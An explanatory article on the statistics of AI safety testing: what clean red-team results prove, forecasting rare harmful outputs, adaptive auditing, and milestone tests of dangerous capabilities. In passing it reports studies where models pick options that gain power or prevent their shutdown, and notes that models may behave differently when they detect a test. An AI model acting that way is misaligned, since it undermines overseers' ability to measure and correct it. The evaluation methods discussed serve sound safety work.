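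She also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator is sure that a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and considers the two equally likely. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, so the regulator should be about 93% confident in the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise the regulator's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%.

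A test that finds one harmful answer can still be evidence that a model has the lower of two failure rates. In 520 answers, the regulator should expect about five harmful ones at a failure rate of 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. Finding only one should therefore raise the regulator's confidence in the lower rate to about 87%. An all-or-nothing rule would still fail the model. That may be right if one harmful answer could be catastrophic, but the rule is a poor way to tell which of two ordinary failure rates a model has.

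How much evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds. To tell a 1% failure rate from half that rate, the regulator must see 915 prompts with no failures. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

### When 520 prompts are fewer than they look

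These calculations assume that the prompts are independent draws, so that a safe answer to one doesn't make a safe answer to the next more likely. Real suites often contain many versions of the same request. If a suite consists of groups of ten similar prompts, and the correlation between results within a group is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

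The 520 prompts then count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate roughly doubles, to 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the groups directly.

Testers also have to decide whether to count prompts or answers. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reports that the model's answers to 4 of 328 prompts were more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't publish how many of those were harmful. That number would have been more useful to users, because they receive single answers.

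Sampling more answers to each prompt can expose failures that a single answer misses. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 2% of the time, a tester who tries the prompt three times has a 94% chance of seeing no harmful answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with similar scores on one to three answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Like the 94% figure, Broadwater's estimates assume that the answers are independent, and Broadwater warns that this can make the estimates look more certain than they are.

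A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't show that the suites are unrealistic for their purpose, because most users aren't seeking harmful help. Checking that would require a large public collection of prompts from people who are, and Kaur knows of none.

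### What a failed search is worth

Many red teams don't use a fixed list. They try something, look at the answer and adapt. Kaur's formula covers them if we replace the failure rate with two other numbers: *u*, the chance that the searchers would find harm in an unsafe model, and *s*, the chance that they would find it in a safe one. "Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, not that harmful answers are impossible. If the searchers find nothing, we should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

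(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*).

The table starts from even odds. The rates are illustrative, and the first three rows use Kaur's.

| Searchers find harm in an unsafe model | In a safe model | Chance that the model is unsafe after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 1% | 45% |

The first team is good at finding harm in unsafe models and seldom finds it in safe ones, so we learn a lot when it finds nothing. One such result tells us about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts would for a model that fails once in 1,000. The team in the third row finds harm just as often in safe models as in unsafe ones, perhaps because it counts harmless answers as harmful. It was equally unlikely to find nothing in either kind of model, so we learn nothing from its failure to find harm this time. The fourth team usually finds nothing in either kind, so its failure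 is only slightly reassuring.

For this reason, a high success rate alone does not show that a red team is good at its job. To measure *u*, developers can give the same team a model they know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring *s* is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough.

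The same reasoning applies to tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model is known to be capable of a task, but testers get it to succeed only 5% of the time because their tools or instructions are poor. If they then tested a new model that was just as capable, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. The new model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the success rate with the known model may overstate how often testers would succeed with the new one.

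Kaur warns against counting each message in an adaptive search as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start from scratch without knowing what the expert tried.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

A developer who sees no failures in 900 queries may want to know how many to expect in 90,000. The clean result puts an upper limit of 0.33% on the failure rate, which would allow 300 failures, but the true number could also be zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating each query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Two queries that both got safe answers may have very different elicitation probabilities, say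 one in a billion and one in fifty.

Their method works as follows:

1. They take a random sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they can calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer directly. To cover all the ways of giving a harmful answer, they sample 100 or more answers per query and count.
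2. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high on the other.
4. They extend the line to rarer queries. For a deployment of 90,000 queries, they read off the score that one query in 90,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

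The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. The line means that −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the line gives a worst elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) for 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10^−4) for 1,000 queries. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries (a probability of about 0.2%) and 1.78 for 100,000 (about 1.7%). A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failure.

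To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries, made forecasts from small random samples of them, and compared the forecasts with the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, the share was 72%.

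The average error across these settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

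Jones and colleagues were more accurate when they forecast how common bad queries would be. They counted a query as bad if it would produce the behaviour with more than a set probability, such as 50%, and made forecasts only from tests that contained no such query. The straight-line forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average, and the bell-curve forecasts were wrong by a factor of at least 2,000.

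They also tried the method on misaligned choices by a model whose users aren't attacking it. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give a chatbot, for example to act as a medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power or prevent a shutdown. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the small test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

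Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a model will give at least one harmful answer when it answers every query in a deployment once. Their forecasts from tests of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

All this assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Importance sampling can correct for a known difference, but developers may not know how the queries will change, especially if attackers learn from each other. The forecasts also rest on only ten values, so a different random sample can shift them. Jones and colleagues never tested an extrapolation beyond a factor of 1,000, while a popular model may answer billions of queries. Most of the researchers are employees of Anthropic, they worked with Claude models from 2024, and they published their forecasts without error margins.

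### Auditors who choose the next case as they go

A tester with a budget of 50 cases usually won't draw them all at random in advance. If the model gets two chemistry questions wrong, the tester will want to ask more about chemistry, and may stop after the tenth mistake. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when earlier answers affect which cases come next or when testing stops. Someone who repeats such a test after every answer and stops at the first significant result will eventually report a fault in any model, even one that has none.

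Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that remains valid however the tester chooses the next group of cases and whenever they stop. It tests two opposing claims. Statisticians call a claim that a test tries to refute a *null hypothesis*, or null:

- The *model's null* is that the model has no weak spot. Every group of cases that makes up at least a certain share of use, for example 5%, meets a required accuracy.
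- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's way of searching will find a weak spot within a set number of cases, and will then stay on groups where the model is too inaccurate.

If the results refute the model's null, the model is not robust. If they refute the auditor's null, the model has passed this particular audit. An audit may also refute neither.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. In each round, the auditor picks a group of cases, bets that the model is weak on that group, and then draws a case from it at random. Let *q* be the required accuracy and *a* the lower accuracy that the auditor suspects. A right answer multiplies the money by *a*/*q*, and a wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*).

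If the model's accuracy in the group is exactly *q*, the average multiplier is

*q* × *a*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1.

The bet is fair if the model's accuracy is exactly *q*, and the auditor loses money on average if it is higher. So if the model has no weak spot, no choice of groups can make the bets profitable on average, and the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. If the chance were higher, an auditor who always stopped at 20 would have more than 1 unit on average. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis of no weak spot only after reaching 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true.

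In an invented audit, the required accuracy is 80% and the auditor suspects the true figure is 40%. Each right answer halves the money, and each wrong one triples it. The auditor starts with general science questions and soon turns to chemistry.

| Case | Group | Answer | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all science | right | 0.5 |
| 2 | all science | wrong | 1.5 |
| 3 | chemistry | wrong | 4.5 |
| 4 | chemistry | right | 2.25 |
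| 5 | advanced chemistry | wrong | 6.75 |
| 6 | advanced chemistry | wrong | 20.25 |

After six cases the auditor can stop and conclude that the model's accuracy is below 80% on at least one sufficiently large group. This conclusion is valid as long as the auditor drew each case at random from the chosen group. If the auditor wrote the questions instead, the conclusion applies only to the mix of questions they tend to write. The audit doesn't estimate the model's overall accuracy, because the auditor went looking for mistakes.

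### When passing an audit shows that a model is robust

To refute the auditor's null, the auditor bets in the opposite direction, so that right answers earn money. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully refute this null before the search budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing in 39 cases might still find something in the fortieth. Even after that, passing can take many right answers. If the required accuracy is 80% and the auditor bets on 90%, each right answer multiplies the money by only 1.125, and each wrong answer halves it. The model needs 26 right answers in a row to pass.

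A pass is evidence of robustness only if the auditor is good at finding weak spots. Zhou and colleagues assume in their proof that, whenever a weak spot exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups where the model falls below the required accuracy. For such an auditor, as the search budget grows without limit, the model's null is true exactly when the auditor's null is false. Passing the audit then certifies that the model has no weak spot of the specified size.

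This resembles Kaur's requirement that searchers succeed against unsafe models. An auditor who always asks about biology will never find a weakness in chemistry, so a model's success in that audit is no evidence about chemistry. Some search methods provably meet the condition, such as drawing cases at random and learning from the results where the model is weakest. But the proof doesn't establish how many cases an auditor needs, so it still takes judgement to decide what a pass means after any given number of cases.

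Zhou and colleagues tested the method with GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated models that answered well in biology and physics but badly in chemistry, and one model with no weak spot. The required accuracy was 85%. They didn't give their automated auditor the subject of each question. After each answer, the auditor retrained small neural networks to predict where the next mistake would be.

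This auditor found the weak spot much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly from every subject. The auditors with fixed plans often passed models that were bad at chemistry, so passing their audits did not prove that a model was robust. An ideal auditor, given the weak spot from the start, needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the model had no weak spot, the auditors with better search methods took longer to pass it, because they kept testing the areas where the model was weakest.

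In another experiment, the auditor checked a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time, above the required accuracy of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and could show that the model was not robust.

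These results come mostly from simulated mistakes and one small real dataset of 81 notes. The auditor was a program, and Zhou and colleagues leave it to later work to test how well the method suits human experts.

### Forty failures and the attempts they cover

A pass also applies only to the period of the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until it ends, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

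Even if nobody interferes, a clean record on single attempts may be a poor guide to many attempts in a row. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study this for long dangerous tasks. Models complete such tasks so rarely that testers often divide them into milestones and start the model from a prepared position before each one. In a 2024 study, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts at individual milestones a model with this record could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

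The answer depends on what happens after a failure. If every milestone has the same success rate, the highest plausible rate is about 8.8%, because at that rate forty failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time.

If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance that such a run begins at any given attempt is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. A run can begin at *B* − 3 points in *B* attempts, so the total chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises that limit to 185.

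If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. It has about a 0.8% chance of getting them in ten attempts and more than a 1% chance in eleven. The same forty failures therefore cover only ten attempts if the model keeps its progress, but at least 169 if it loses it. In an attack on a network, the model could lose its progress if defenders shut the intruder out after every mistake, and keep it if they notice nothing.

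Both figures assume that a model never does better in real use than it did from the prepared positions, whatever has happened before. The test can't show whether this is true. Suppose a model adopts a good approach in one campaign in ten and passes every milestone, but passes none in the other nine. Testers who start the model afresh at each milestone will measure a 10% success rate at each one. If they treat the milestones as independent, they will calculate a 1% chance of passing two in two attempts, but the real chance is 10%.
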